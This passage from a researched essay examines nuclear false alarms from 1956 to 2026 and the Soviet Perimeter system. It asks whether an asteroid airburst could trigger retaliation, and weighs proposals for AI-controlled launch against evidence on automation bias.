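The first official explanation was therefore wrong, but harmless. Unlike the politician who blamed an American weapon for the Chelyabinsk explosion, Kyiv's officials gave a peaceful explanation, which was plausible because NASA had already announced that RHESSI was about to fall. The videos and official statements are good evidence that the flash happened and caused confusion, but they do not prove that it was a meteor or show that anyone mistook it for a nuclear explosion.

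The Pacific explosion of October 1990 came closer to a false alarm than any of these other events, because the satellites produced an ambiguous report. In 2002 and 2018, mistaking the event for an attack was only a hypothetical possibility.

### Did geese or swans ever cause an alarm?

Lists of nuclear close calls often include birds. Scripps News' *That One Time The Moon Nearly Sparked Nuclear War* mentions "unidentified aircraft" that turned out to be swans. In the fuller version of this story, NORAD received reports of aircraft over Turkey on 5 November 1956, during the Suez crisis, along with other signs of a possible Soviet offensive. The aircraft were supposedly a flock of swans.

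That version cannot be entirely right, because NORAD did not exist in November 1956. The United States and Canada agreed to create it in late 1957, according to Knipp and colleagues' history of the 1967 storm. An earlier American command might still have received a report of unidentified aircraft, but the error suggests that someone wrote or altered the familiar version later. Scripps News repeats the story only in passing and cites no original record of the swans.

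The geese story is vaguer. Retellings usually set it on the Distant Early Warning (DEW) Line, a chain of Arctic radars built to detect Soviet bombers, but rarely give a date or a station. Birds reflect radar waves, so a flock could certainly have appeared on a screen. But an echo is much less serious than an attack warning, and the official histories describe other causes.

Wainstein's study describes false alarms on the DEW Line in detail. Between May and September 1958, Strategic Air Command tested the line by flying 12 aircraft through its coverage in 73 flights. The main search radars detected every flight, but their automatic alarm went off about 9,750 times, and operators judged only 14 percent of the alarms genuine, leaving roughly 8,400 false ones, or nearly 70 a day. A second type of radar sometimes produced four false alarms a minute, and its operators lost confidence in it.

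The suspected causes were clouds, ice and electronic interference, "among other things". Wainstein does not say whether the other things included birds. The early false alarms at the BMEWS stations came from the Moon, electrical interference and orbiting satellites, and Ray's description of them does not mention birds either.

So neither bird story is a documented case of an attack warning. The false alarms from cloud and ice are better supported, although Wainstein describes these causes only as suspected. These alarms were also much less dangerous than those of 1960 and 1983, because the DEW Line was meant to detect bombers, which would have taken hours to reach most American cities. That left time to send fighters to look.

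## What do false alarms with human and technical causes add?

Test software, a failed computer chip and a research rocket have caused false alarms at least as serious as those from the Moon and the Sun. In the American cases of 1979 and 1980, officers found the error by checking satellite and radar data, which showed no missiles. Several other alarms with human causes began with a real object in the sky, so faults and natural triggers are not always easy to separate.

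### Test data at NORAD, 9 November 1979

Shortly before 9 a.m. on 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD's headquarters and the Pentagon's command centres showed a massive Soviet attack, with 1,400 ballistic missiles approaching North America, according to the National Security Archive. The picture was coherent because it came from software written to simulate such an attack, and NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that it was false.

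In *NORAD False Alarm*, Odom (1979) forwarded Defense Secretary Harold Brown's explanation of the alarm for President Carter. Brown wrote that officers at the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command noticed within a minute that something was wrong. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars that should have detected them were working normally and had detected none. The warning satellites were also working and had detected no launches. Officers could make this comparison because some sensors sent them data directly as well as through NORAD's computers.

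Brown said it took less than six minutes to dismiss the attack as a false alarm. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes, counted from when the test data, which ran for three minutes, first appeared. Meanwhile, ten fighters took off, as did the plane from which a president would command a nuclear war, though the president was not on board.

Accounts differ on how far the nuclear forces reacted. Brown told Carter that nobody had ordered them to a higher state of alert. PBS reports that land-based missile crews received a preliminary warning, which is compatible with Brown's statement. Kimball (2019) contradicts Brown, writing in *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe* that bombers and missiles went on full alert. Brown had a motive to reassure the president, but his memorandum is the better evidence because it dates from the same month as the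 false alarm.

According to the National Security Archive, simulation software running on NORAD's computers "was inexplicably transferred into the regular warning display". The Archive therefore calls it a distortion to blame someone for loading the wrong training tape, as many accounts do. The U.S. Space Force describes a planned test of new warning software, which was supposed to run on an off-line backup system. NORAD's commander later admitted that engineers could not reproduce the exact failure. The Air Force therefore moved testing to a separate site, which cost $16 million according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, the congressional audit office.

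Five days after the alarm, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". The precautions could also have alarmed Moscow. When journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might respond to an American alert and start a chain reaction, an official would not rule it out.

### The failed chip, June 1980

At about 2:26 a.m. Washington time on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. The timeline below comes mainly from *False Missile Alert* (1980), a U.S. Department of Defense memorandum from Brown to Carter.

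| Minutes after the first false display | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | Strategic Air Command's display shows 2 missiles, then 200; no other command centre shows any |
| Under 2 | Strategic Air Command orders bomber crews to start their engines |
| 6 | Its display shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 12 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 missiles, and soon afterwards 220 that have supposedly already landed |
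| 32 | Officers end their emergency conference |
| 33 | Strategic Air Command ends its alert |

The crews decided the warning was false long before the alert ended. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a Senate investigation, found that all the command posts had done so within minutes. No sensor had detected a missile, the numbers did not follow the pattern of an attack, and the command posts' displays disagreed. NORAD's own display, which received its data by another route, showed nothing. *3/6 June False Indications* (Budura, 1980), a Pentagon talking paper, also records that no sensor detected anything.

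The fault was in the equipment that sent NORAD's results to the other command posts. To check that the lines were open, NORAD continuously sent a warning message that gave the number of attacking missiles as zero. A 46-cent chip failed and began randomly changing some zeros to twos. In a three-digit count, that can produce only seven false numbers: 002, 020, 022, 200, 202, 220 and 222.

After 3 June, programmers changed the software to recognise a repeat of the error. On 6 June, the error returned while NORAD was running the same equipment to find the cause. The new software did not immediately identify it, even though the error followed a regular pattern. Bomber crews started their engines again, and the alert lasted 17 minutes.

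On 3 June, one military response went ahead even though nobody still believed there was an attack. The Pentagon's duty officer called a higher-level conference to close the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. However, the standard procedure for such a conference also required the Pacific Command's airborne command post to prepare for take-off. The aircraft took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no attack. Unlike the aircraft, a missile launched under a similar rule could not return.

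This was probably also the night on which Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, nearly woke the president to recommend retaliation. As the story goes, an aide called Brzezinski at 3 a.m. and reported 2,200 missiles. In 2012 the National Security Archive dated the call to November 1979. Kimball, who revised the account in 2020 after the Archive published more documents, dates it to 3 June 1980. The hour fits the later date much better, and 2,200 contains only twos and zeros. Kimball still blames simulation software for the call, apparently confusing the two alarms.

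NORAD changed its test message so it no longer looked like an attack warning, and added a display of what it was sending to other centres. Strategic Air Command told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should check NORAD's data against data received directly from the sensors before alerting crews. In *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*, Brzezinski told Carter that a permanent secure telephone link would help staff override false computer reports. These measures addressed known faults, but about four years later GAO's testimony *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* reported that false events had not stopped.

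Hart and Goldwater also worried about the opposite mistake. They noticed confusion in the command posts after the crews rejected the data, and asked whether those crews could have recognised a real attack that began with a computer error.

### Soviet training and calibration data, 1978 and 1979

The Soviet Union had a similar accident almost two years before NORAD's. On 13 January 1978, a senior Communist Party official visited an early-warning radar in the Far East. Podvig recounts that the commander put the site's combat computer into training mode for a demonstration, without telling the division or army headquarters. The training data simulated a missile attack from China. The computer sent the alarm to every higher command centre, including the General Staff's. The early-warning army's command centre cancelled it about seven minutes before the simulated missiles were due to land.

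Podvig does not explain how the army's command centre discovered the mistake. Soviet early-warning satellites would have been little help, because they watched American missile fields, not Chinese ones. A telephone call to the radar site could have revealed the error, but only if the commander there answered honestly and in time.

In March 1979, a computer treated the path of an American missile as real, although the Soviet military was using the path only for calibration. Neither this alarm nor the one in 1978 activated the procedure for a retaliatory launch. As in 1983, it probably helped that Soviet operators were used to malfunctions.

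Soviet officers showed the same suspicion in the mid-1970s, when they received a false order rather than a false warning. A malfunction sent an automatic order to go on combat alert to about thirty command centres of the Strategic Rocket Forces, which operated the land-based missiles. Only one division obeyed, and the other centres recognised the order as a mistake. A machine programmed to carry out any correctly formatted order would have obeyed it at every centre.

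### The Norwegian rocket, 25 January 1995

The Norwegian alarm began when a four-stage Black Brant XII research rocket took off from the island of Andøya to study the northern lights. The rocket was much larger than any launched from the site before. A Russian radar on the Kola peninsula detected it, and the early-warning system apparently raised an alarm.

Forden and colleagues reconstructed why the rocket resembled a Trident, the long-range missile carried by American submarines. The first two stages fell away before they were high enough for the radar to detect. The third also burned out below the radar's horizon, but its momentum carried it into view behind the fourth stage, much as a Trident's discarded first stage trails the missile. The fourth stage then matched the speed and height of a Trident's second stage. The rocket also dropped its nose cone at about the same point in flight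 as a Trident would.

The rocket was flying away from Russia, but it crossed the route that missiles from the main American fields would take to Moscow. A nuclear explosion high above that route could have blinded Russian radars before a larger attack. Satellites watching the missile fields probably showed no launches, which made such an attack hard to believe, but their data could not rule out further missiles from submarines in the Atlantic or Pacific.

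Russian leaders reportedly followed the rocket for about ten minutes before ending the alert. Forden and colleagues estimate that a Trident attack from the Atlantic could destroy Moscow less than ten minutes after radar first detected it. If both figures are right, the reassurance came too late to help leaders decide whether to launch on warning.

President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase, known as Cheget, which connects the president with the military leadership. PBS accepts his account and describes Russia as briefly "poised" to launch a full-scale attack. Podvig argues that Yeltsin probably did not use the briefcase. No knowledgeable source without a stake in the story has confirmed that he did, and some evidence suggests that officials showed him the day after the launch how it worked.

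Podvig has changed his view. In their 2000 article, he and Forden wrote that Yeltsin was directly involved in assessing the alarm. Podvig's evidence for the later demonstration is also thin, consisting of a message that Bruce Blair, the specialist on nuclear command, sent him in 2014. The activation is doubtful but not disproved. Even if Yeltsin did open the briefcase, he and the military leaders could at most have issued the preliminary command at that stage, and there is no account of them doing so.

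Norway, whose advance notice had probably never reached the radar operators, updated its notification procedures afterwards, though Podvig does not describe the changes.

### Public alerts in Hawaii, Dubai and Lithuania

Civil authorities also send missile and air-raid warnings to the public. Three recent alerts had different causes, and one may not have been a false alarm.

In Hawaii on 13 January 2018, a state emergency worker mistook a drill for a real attack and sent a missile warning to phones across the islands. The state took 38 minutes to send a correction. An exercise had also entered a live warning system at NORAD in 1979.

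On 26 June 2026, the interior ministry of the United Arab Emirates sent a missile alert to phones in Dubai and quickly told people to disregard it. The United States and Iran had reached an interim ceasefire the week before. 95.5 WSB's *Missile alert goes off in Dubai* (2026) called the alert a likely mistake, but nobody explained its cause that day.

Lithuania's alert of 18 October 2026 followed a real radar track of an unidentified object. The authorities closed Kaunas airport, NATO fighters took off, and officials told people to take shelter. The News International's *'Red alert' issued after an unidentified flying object raises security concerns* (2026) reported that searchers had found possible drone debris and that the authorities were still investigating an explosion. If the debris came from a drone, the warning correctly identified an intruder, whatever the drone's purpose.

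### Do other sensors expose the error?

A false warning from a faulty computer should conflict with readings from the other sensors, whereas all of them can detect a real natural explosion. Two more American alarms help test this contrast, because each began with a real object unrelated to an attack.

On 3 October 1979, a radar at Mount Hebo in Oregon detected a used rocket body about to fall out of orbit. Odom (1979), in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, wrote that one of three West Coast radars had reported, with high confidence, a submarine-launched missile due to land about 280 kilometres off the Oregon coast. On 15 March 1980, the Soviet Union launched four submarine-launched missiles for training. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, noted that the possible paths for one of them included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon.

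| Alarm | Source of the signal | Evidence that helped to correct it |
|---|---|---|
| NORAD, 1979 | Simulation software | Satellites and radars detected no missiles |
| NORAD, June 1980 | Failed chip | Sensors detected nothing; displays disagreed |
| Soviet Far East, 1978 | Training data | Not publicly recorded |
| Mount Hebo, 1979 | Falling rocket body | Identification of the object |
| Soviet training, March 1980 | Real missiles | Their actual paths |
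| Norway, 1995 | Research rocket | Its path, and probably satellite data |
| Thule, 1960 | The Moon | No predicted impacts |
| Solar storm, 1967 | Radio burst from the Sun | Solar observatories |
| Soviet satellite, 1983 | Sunlight on cloud | The satellite's own images |
| Pacific, 1990 | Exploding asteroid | Months of analysis |

The two NORAD faults fit the contrast well, partly because of how engineers had connected the sensors. Hart and Goldwater report that the satellites and the newest submarine-warning radar sent data directly to all four main command posts, while the other sensors reported only to NORAD, which passed on the results. If every sensor had reported only to NORAD, a fault there could have corrupted both the alarm and the evidence against it.

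The contrast works less well for the Moon and for sunlight on cloud. Each misled one kind of sensor, so another kind could show that the alarm was false, as satellites did when NORAD's computers raised one in 1979. The 1990 asteroid fits the contrast better, because the explosion was real and further measurements would have confirmed it.

Although people built them, the Norwegian rocket, the falling rocket body and the Soviet test missiles have more in common with the asteroid than with the failed chip. Checking the radar would have confirmed that an object was there, but crews still had to find out what it was or where it was going. With a rocket, they could keep watching its path. After an explosion there is no path to watch, so they would have to work out the cause from the flash and the blast.

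Where the error enters the system therefore matters more than whether its cause is natural. Raw sensor data can expose an error that begins in a computer further along the chain, and a different kind of sensor can expose a misreading by the first one. When the sensors correctly report a real object or explosion, the false alarm can be corrected only by identifying what they detected. GAO made a similar distinction in 1981. It considered the test-data and chip failures preventable, but expected misread objects to cause alarms again because "no system can be built to cover all exceptions".

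The errors that could affect a machine in charge of retaliation depend on which data it received. On 9 November 1979, NORAD's processed messages would have shown it a convincing mass attack, while data directly from the satellites and radars would have shown none. But a direct connection to those sensors would also have exposed the machine to the real flash of any asteroid that exploded within their view.

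## Would any existing system retaliate on its own?

No public evidence shows that any nuclear-armed state operates a system that would retaliate without a human decision. The closest known example is Perimeter, also called Dead Hand, which the Soviet Union built in case an attack killed its leaders and which Russia reportedly still maintains. Most evidence suggests that officers at a surviving command post would have to order the launch. However, some former Soviet officials have described a fully automatic version, and if one of their descriptions is accurate, an exploding asteroid could set it off.

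### How Perimeter works

Soviet planners intended to wait for nuclear explosions before retaliating, but the first explosions might kill the people who had to give the order. Perimeter was meant to solve that problem. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a 2001 book that Podvig edited, and Podvig's 2025 paper describe five steps:

1. The leaders authorise a reserve command post to retaliate, probably when they send the preliminary command that makes a launch physically possible. They would normally do this after a missile warning, but in a crisis they could do it without one.
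2. Sensors confirm nuclear explosions on national territory.
3. The reserve post establishes that it has lost contact with the leadership and the General Staff's central command post.
4. The reserve post issues a launch order, using its own authorisation codes.
5. Command rockets take off and broadcast the order over the missile fields for 20 to 50 minutes.

It is not known how much freedom the officers at the reserve post have. Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet colonel who helped build Perimeter, was one of the few insiders to discuss this. The journalist Nicholas Thompson interviewed him for *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009). ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* reports that, in Yarynich's account, the system checks for explosions with seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors and then tries to contact the leaders. If a line to the General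 Staff still works, and 15 minutes to an hour passes without further signs of attack, the system shuts down. If the line does not work, authority to launch passes to whoever is on duty in the bunker.

Thompson asked whether any officer in that position would simply follow the checklist and launch. Yarynich replied, "I cannot say if I would push the button."

### Was there ever an automatic mode?

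Perimeter's designers originally planned an automatic mode. According to the 2001 chapter, if the leaders had activated Perimeter and then sent no order to stop within a set time, the command rockets would have launched automatically. Leaders who received a doubtful warning could therefore have started the countdown and cancelled it if the warning proved false. The planners rejected this mode because they might have been unable to stop the program once it was running.

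Former officials gave conflicting accounts when American researchers interviewed them in the early 1990s. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) summarises a conversation with Varfolomei Korobushin, a retired general who had been responsible for the Strategic Rocket Forces' control systems. Korobushin said in December 1992 that a system was in place that would launch all remaining missiles without anyone pushing a button, even if every leader and command centre had been lost.

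Nine months later, the missile specialist Viktor Surikov told Hines that the automatic trigger had never been built. He said that his team had designed it and two senior officials had approved it, but that Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the General Staff, had rejected it on the advice of a trusted general. Hines and colleagues identify that general as Korobushin, who had told the Americans that the automatic system existed.

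A third witness, Vitaly Kataev, had advised the Communist Party's Central Committee on the defence industry. In a June 1993 interview that *The Crowded Path to Unlimited Soviet Arsenals* reproduces, Kataev described two ways of launching the command rockets. The leaders could order the launch directly, or they could unblock automatic triggers beside the rockets and let the sensors set off the launch.

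A Soviet document supports Surikov. Podvig (2006), in *Dr. Strangelove meets reality*, published part of a 1985 paper by Oleg Belyakov, the head of the Central Committee's military industry department. Belyakov complained that a proposal for a fully automated retaliation system had not received enough attention. Under the proposal, the leaders would have switched the system on in a crisis, "with a notification to the adversary". Belyakov probably would not have made this complaint if the system had already been in service.

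The 1985 document is better evidence than the interviews because it was written at the time by someone with no foreign audience to impress. The interview records are summaries based on notes, and Korobushin's switches inconsistently between what the system would do and what it "would have" done. Podvig concludes from the Soviet documents that the command system never operated in an automatic mode.

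Under Perimeter, once a silo receives the signal from a command rocket, its missile can launch without any action by the local crew. This feature may have encouraged the belief that the system would retaliate on its own. Podvig distinguishes this kind of launch from an automatic decision to retaliate, since somebody still has to launch the command rockets.

The Moscow Times (2020) still repeated reports that Perimeter would launch missiles automatically, in an article about Vladimir Putin urging officials to keep upgrading Russia's nuclear command system. Secret upgrades could have changed how Perimeter works, but nobody has published evidence that they made it automatic.

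### An asteroid over Moscow

Suppose an asteroid like Chelyabinsk's explodes 30 kilometres above Moscow. It would have to meet each of Perimeter's conditions in turn.

**Prior activation.** An asteroid cannot activate Dead Hand, so in normal peacetime the process would end at this step. When Hines asked whether an earthquake could trigger the system, Korobushin answered that it was not switched on and would be activated only in a crisis. But a crisis can last for years, which weakens this protection. Kataev, who took part in the same conversation, said that the Central Committee's defence department had regarded the early 1980s as a pre-war period and kept someone on duty every night.

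Whether an asteroid could meet the nuclear-explosion condition depends on which signals the system needs and whether it needs all of them. The accounts disagree on both points. Beudot's *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, included in the table, describes three duty officers waiting beneath the Urals.

| Account | Signals | Could an asteroid meet the test? |
|---|---|---|
| Korobushin | A combination of light, radioactivity and overpressure | No, because it emits no nuclear radiation |
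| Kataev | Light, seismic shock, radiation or a change in air density | Yes, with light alone |
| Surikov | Seismic shock, light and radiation | Only if radiation is optional |
| Yarynich | Seismic shock, radiation and air pressure | Only if radiation is optional |
| Beudot | Seismic shock, light and overpressure | Possibly, if the thresholds are low |

A mandatory radiation check is the clearest technical barrier to a natural event triggering retaliation. Pressure thresholds would also help. The 2001 chapter uses a pressure rise of 0.3 atmospheres as the level that destroys ordinary city buildings. A sensor set to that level would trigger only at about ten times the pressure rise measured at Chelyabinsk. The Soviet thresholds are not public.

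Designers might still have had a reason to accept any one signal. An attack could destroy some sensors, and air absorbs radiation from a distant explosion, so a system that required every signal might not respond to a real attack. But Kataev's "or" is a single word in an interviewer's notes, which is weak evidence of how the system combined its signals.

**Loss of contact.** The asteroid would probably not cause a loss of contact. A blast like Chelyabinsk's would not destroy hardened bunkers or buried cables, and it would not produce an electromagnetic pulse strong enough to disable electronics. The lines would have to fail for another reason, such as sabotage or a cyberattack during the same crisis. If Yarynich was right about the waiting period, the system would shut down within an hour with a line working and no further explosions.

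The officers at the reserve post would be the last barrier to a launch order. They might notice that there had been only one explosion and that radars had tracked no missiles. But they might not have access to either fact, and their instruments would already show that Moscow had been hit and was not answering.

In Podvig's version, the asteroid would have to arrive after the leaders had activated the system, register on the sensors as an attack, coincide with a separate communications failure and mislead the crew. Kataev's version has far fewer barriers. He expected the leaders to be dead by the time the triggers fired, but the interview mentions no test to confirm this. If the leaders had unblocked the triggers, a flash above the sensors might have been enough.

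### Explosion triggers and missile warnings fail in opposite ways

Waiting for explosions before retaliating guards against false missile reports, but an asteroid impact could still trigger a counter-attack. Launch on warning guards against asteroid impacts but is vulnerable to false missile reports. The table compares three possible rules for retaliation.

| Event | Missile warning only | Explosion only | Both |
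|---|---|---|---|
| The Moon in 1960, or sunlight on cloud in 1983 | Could trigger | Would not | Would not |
| Asteroid airburst | Would usually not | Could trigger | Would usually not |
| Real attack after an enemy has disabled the warning system | Might fail | Would trigger | Might fail |

Requiring both signals gives the best protection against natural triggers, but it would also let an enemy prevent retaliation by disabling the early-warning system (last row), which a dead hand is supposed to rule out.

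The ordinary Soviet launch procedure came close to requiring both a leader's order and a detected attack. According to the 2001 chapter, the supreme commander could not issue a launch order until the early-warning system had sent a "missile attack" signal. For a first strike, officers would have had to create that signal by hand, so the leader could not have started a war alone. Perimeter weakened this safeguard because the leaders could activate it before anyone had detected an attack.

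Not everyone accepts that Soviet forces would have waited for explosions. Korobushin told Hines that the main aim had been a system able to launch as soon as it detected enemy launches. Radar would confirm an attack about 14 minutes before the first impact. The leaders might take ten minutes to decide, the order would reach the launch sites in 13 seconds, and the missiles would need another 60 seconds to get ready:

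14 min − 10 min − 13 s − 60 s = 2 min 47 s

By this calculation, Soviet missiles could have left their silos almost three minutes before the first warhead arrived. The 2001 chapter also describes launch on warning as the main Soviet option. Podvig now rejects that view, partly because of what the defence official Gennady Khromov later told him. The two positions can be reconciled because Korobushin was describing what the equipment could do, and Khromov when the leaders planned to use it.

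The Soviet Union could wait before retaliating because it could still strike back after losing most of its missiles. Podvig cites a Soviet document based on the assumption that only about 15 percent of mobile launchers would survive an attack, and that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

### Launch policies and promises of human control

Russia's nuclear doctrine has become more permissive on paper, since the 2024 version added massive air and space attacks to the missile launches covered in 2020. Podvig notes that the doctrine does not say these attacks have to be nuclear. It seems to require a threat to Russia's sovereignty or territory, but the wording is vague, probably on purpose. Russia has the technical means to launch on warning. If it came to rely on doing so, false missile reports would become more dangerous and asteroids less dangerous.

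The United States keeps the option of launching before Russian missiles land, but has promised to leave the decision to people. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration committed to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France made a similar commitment that year. In 2023, four members of Congress proposed a bill to ban funding for any system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control, but Congress did not pass it that session. In December 2024, Congress adopted a milder statement of policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out the president's nuclear decisions.

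China has promised since its first nuclear test in 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first. For decades it kept most warheads apart from their missiles, so it could realistically retaliate only after absorbing an attack. Since 2020, Pentagon reports have described a move towards launch on warning, which the Chinese military calls "early warning counterstrike", supported by new satellites, radars and some 320 missile silos. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia was not part of that agreement or of the American, British and French commitment.

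These promises do not fully rule out retaliation triggered by a natural event. The American-Chinese agreement covers the decision to use nuclear weapons, but not the software leaders rely on to judge whether an attack is under way. It also does not specify when humans must make the decision. A government could argue that its leaders had exercised control when they switched on an automatic system, even if an asteroid set it off a week later.

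North Korea has gone furthest toward automatic retaliation. Its 2022 law on nuclear forces requires a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately", under a plan decided in advance, if an enemy attack endangers the command system. This may mean only that officers have standing orders to fire, and there is no public evidence that a computer would do it. But officers with such orders could still launch if they mistook an explosion over Pyongyang for an attack and could not reach their leader.

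### The proposal for an American dead hand

In August 2019, Lowther and McGiffin, two American specialists in nuclear deterrence, argued in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* that the United States might need an automatic system of its own because the time available for a decision was shrinking. Soviet bombers would have taken hours to arrive, land-based missiles take about 30 minutes, and missiles from submarines take about 15. A hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at more than five times the speed of sound, might hit as little as six minutes after launch.

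Under Lowther and McGiffin's proposal, the president would decide in advance how to respond to each kind of attack. AI would then detect an attack, choose the matching response and direct the forces to carry it out. They stress that this would go well beyond Perimeter, which they describe as a "dead man" switch, because the AI would assess the incoming threat itself.

They consider three alternatives. The United States could build forces that are harder to destroy, such as missiles on roads and railways. It could strike first when intelligence showed that an attack was imminent. Or it could place its own missiles closer to its adversaries, in the hope that shared vulnerability would lead to arms control. They find serious drawbacks in each, but they also acknowledge that AI has failed many times, and that nobody can practise nuclear war repeatedly, the way a program learns the board game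 Go.

Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, summarised the proposal as giving AI control over the launch button. The most detailed reply, Luke O'Brien's *Whither Skynet?* (2019), disputed the claim that new weapons had left the president with too little time. Russia's Avangard glider, for example, is slower over a long distance than an ordinary intercontinental missile, so it gives more warning. Cruise missiles fired from submarines near Washington are hard to detect, but they were already a threat during the Cold War. Even a successful attack on the capital would leave American missile submarines at sea.

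O'Brien also objects that an automatic system might have to act on false or incomplete data. Go has no hidden pieces, so a program always has complete information about the board. In a nuclear crisis, an enemy would try to feed false information to American sensors, and in the first days of a war the system might lose the satellites and communication links it relied on. O'Brien would let AI help analysts sort intelligence but leave decisions to people. To protect the chain of command, O'Brien suggests cheaper measures, including mobile command posts, a presidential aircraft that can refuel in flight, and sealed orders for submarine captains to open if their government has been destroyed.

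O'Brien has the better argument. The United States gains little from an instant response if its submarines can retaliate later, and sealed orders would deal with the president's death without requiring a machine to judge whether an attack is real. Lowther and McGiffin are right that some weapons could leave very little time, but a short deadline also makes false alarms harder to correct. In 1979, officers needed almost six minutes to dismiss the simulated attack on NORAD's screens, so a machine with a six-minute deadline might have launched at about the time they finished.

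The proposed system would probably ignore an asteroid, because it would look for incoming missiles. Its natural triggers would be more like the Moon, which caused a false alarm in 1960, or the sunlit clouds that caused one in 1983.

### Conventional defences that already fire automatically

Some conventional weapons can already select a target and fire without waiting for a person. The Phalanx gun, carried on ships, can detect, track and shoot at incoming missiles on its own, because a crew may have only seconds to react. In February 1991, during the Gulf War, the American frigate *Jarrett* had its Phalanx in an automatic mode when the nearby battleship *Missouri* released chaff, a cloud of metallic strips that confuses missile radars. The gun fired at the chaff and hit the *Missouri*.

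The Patriot air-defence system made deadlier mistakes during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 2 April, Patriot radars reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. The system launched interceptors, which shot down an American F/A-18 fighter and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. By later accounts, the crew had been told only to make the launchers ready, but the battery was in automatic mode and fired once they did.

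Ten days earlier, another Patriot battery had shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. The computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radar missile. The Tornado was descending towards the battery much as such a missile would, and the equipment that should have identified it as friendly was not working. A British inquiry found that the computer's criteria for recognising these missiles were too broad. The battery also lacked the communications equipment to connect to the wider radar network, so the crew could not easily check the classification.

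The conditions in Iraq made such errors likely. An American review in 2005 counted about 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft, while Patriot batteries engaged only nine ballistic missiles. Almost everything in the sky was friendly, but Patriot was designed for heavy missile attacks, and the army had trained operators to trust the software.

None of these errors had a natural cause, and conventional defences accept a higher risk of error because hesitation can lead to the loss of a ship or a base. But the errors show that armed forces have let machines fire at targets because they resembled threats, and that the machines have been wrong. The Tornado case is also evidence against relying on a human veto alone, because the missile crew, unlike the one on 2 April, had to approve the launch and had about a minute to reject the computer's identification.

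## Would a human or an AI recognise a natural event in time?

People have rejected every known false warning of a nuclear attack before anyone retaliated, often using knowledge that was not in the sensor data. An AI could measure a flash much faster than a crew and might identify a fireball within seconds, but it would have few large natural events and no real attacks to learn from. No public test seems to have compared an AI with a warning crew, so the evidence comes from past alarms and experiments on other tasks.

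### How people knew that an alarm was false

Crews have relied on four main clues. The last column of the table applies to a classifier trained only on sensor data. A classifier is a program that sorts signals into categories such as missile, nuclear explosion or lightning.

| Clue | Example | Would the classifier have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Political context | In 1983, Petrov thought a surprise attack unlikely | No |
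| Size of the attack | Petrov expected far more than five missiles | It could count the missiles, but not judge whether the number made sense |
| Distrust of the equipment | Petrov's crew knew that the new system produced false alarms | No, unless engineers added a record of past faults |
| Raw data | In 1979 and 1980, satellites and radars showed no missiles | Yes, if it received data directly from the sensors |

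A program would need some model of an attacker's aims to classify five missiles as too few for a real attack. Engineers could add a rule to ignore small attacks, but a real attack might begin with a single explosion meant to blind radars.

Podvig, citing an interview with the defence official Gennady Khromov, writes that Soviet leaders might not have retaliated against a single missile or even a single nuclear explosion, presumably because they would have considered it an accident. Such restraint would be good protection against retaliating by mistake after an asteroid impact, which normally causes only one explosion. A machine would hold back in the same way only if its designers had programmed it to.

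Soviet officers expected a nuclear war to follow a long crisis, which made it easier to dismiss an alarm that came without one. During a crisis, the same reasoning makes a false alarm more believable. Podvig considers hostility between the United States and Russia more intense now than at any time since the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, so the political context may be less reassuring than it was for Petrov.

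People can also reject an order that looks correct. In the mid-1970s, a malfunction sent about thirty Soviet command centres an order to go on combat alert. All but one rejected it, but the remaining unit went on alert. The incident did not test how crews would respond to a launch order.

### Would more reliable machines make crews less sceptical?

According to Podvig, the poor reliability of Soviet warning systems was one of the things that reduced the danger, because operators tended to interpret ambiguous signals as further malfunctions. This protection was unintended, and more reliable equipment could weaken it.

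Suppose engineers reduce false alarms from one a month to one every ten years. If the alarms occur at random, an officer who serves for three years has about a 74 percent chance of never seeing one. An officer's first alarm may therefore seem more credible than it would have to Petrov. Somewhat more trust would be justified, because false alarms are rarer. But the alarm could still easily be false, since real nuclear attacks are so rare that no early-warning system has ever detected one.

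Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review which found that people made more errors from automation bias when a system was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. This supports the concern that people may rely too much on more reliable warning systems, although the review did not study nuclear crews.

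Kahn and her co-authors also ran one of the few experiments on automation bias with a military sample. In May 2025, they tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. Everyone in the 2022 group was 25 or under and had some university education.

Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most trials, an AI or a human analyst then gave an opinion, and participants could change their answer. The opinion was wrong about half the time. The researchers measured automation bias in the easier trials, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

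When the AI was wrong, cadets switched to its answer 8.3 percent of the time, compared with 18.2 percent for the civilians. These figures are adjusted for age, sex, skill at the task and attitudes to AI. They exclude participants whose first answer already matched the AI's mistake, so the share who ended up agreeing with a wrong AI was higher.

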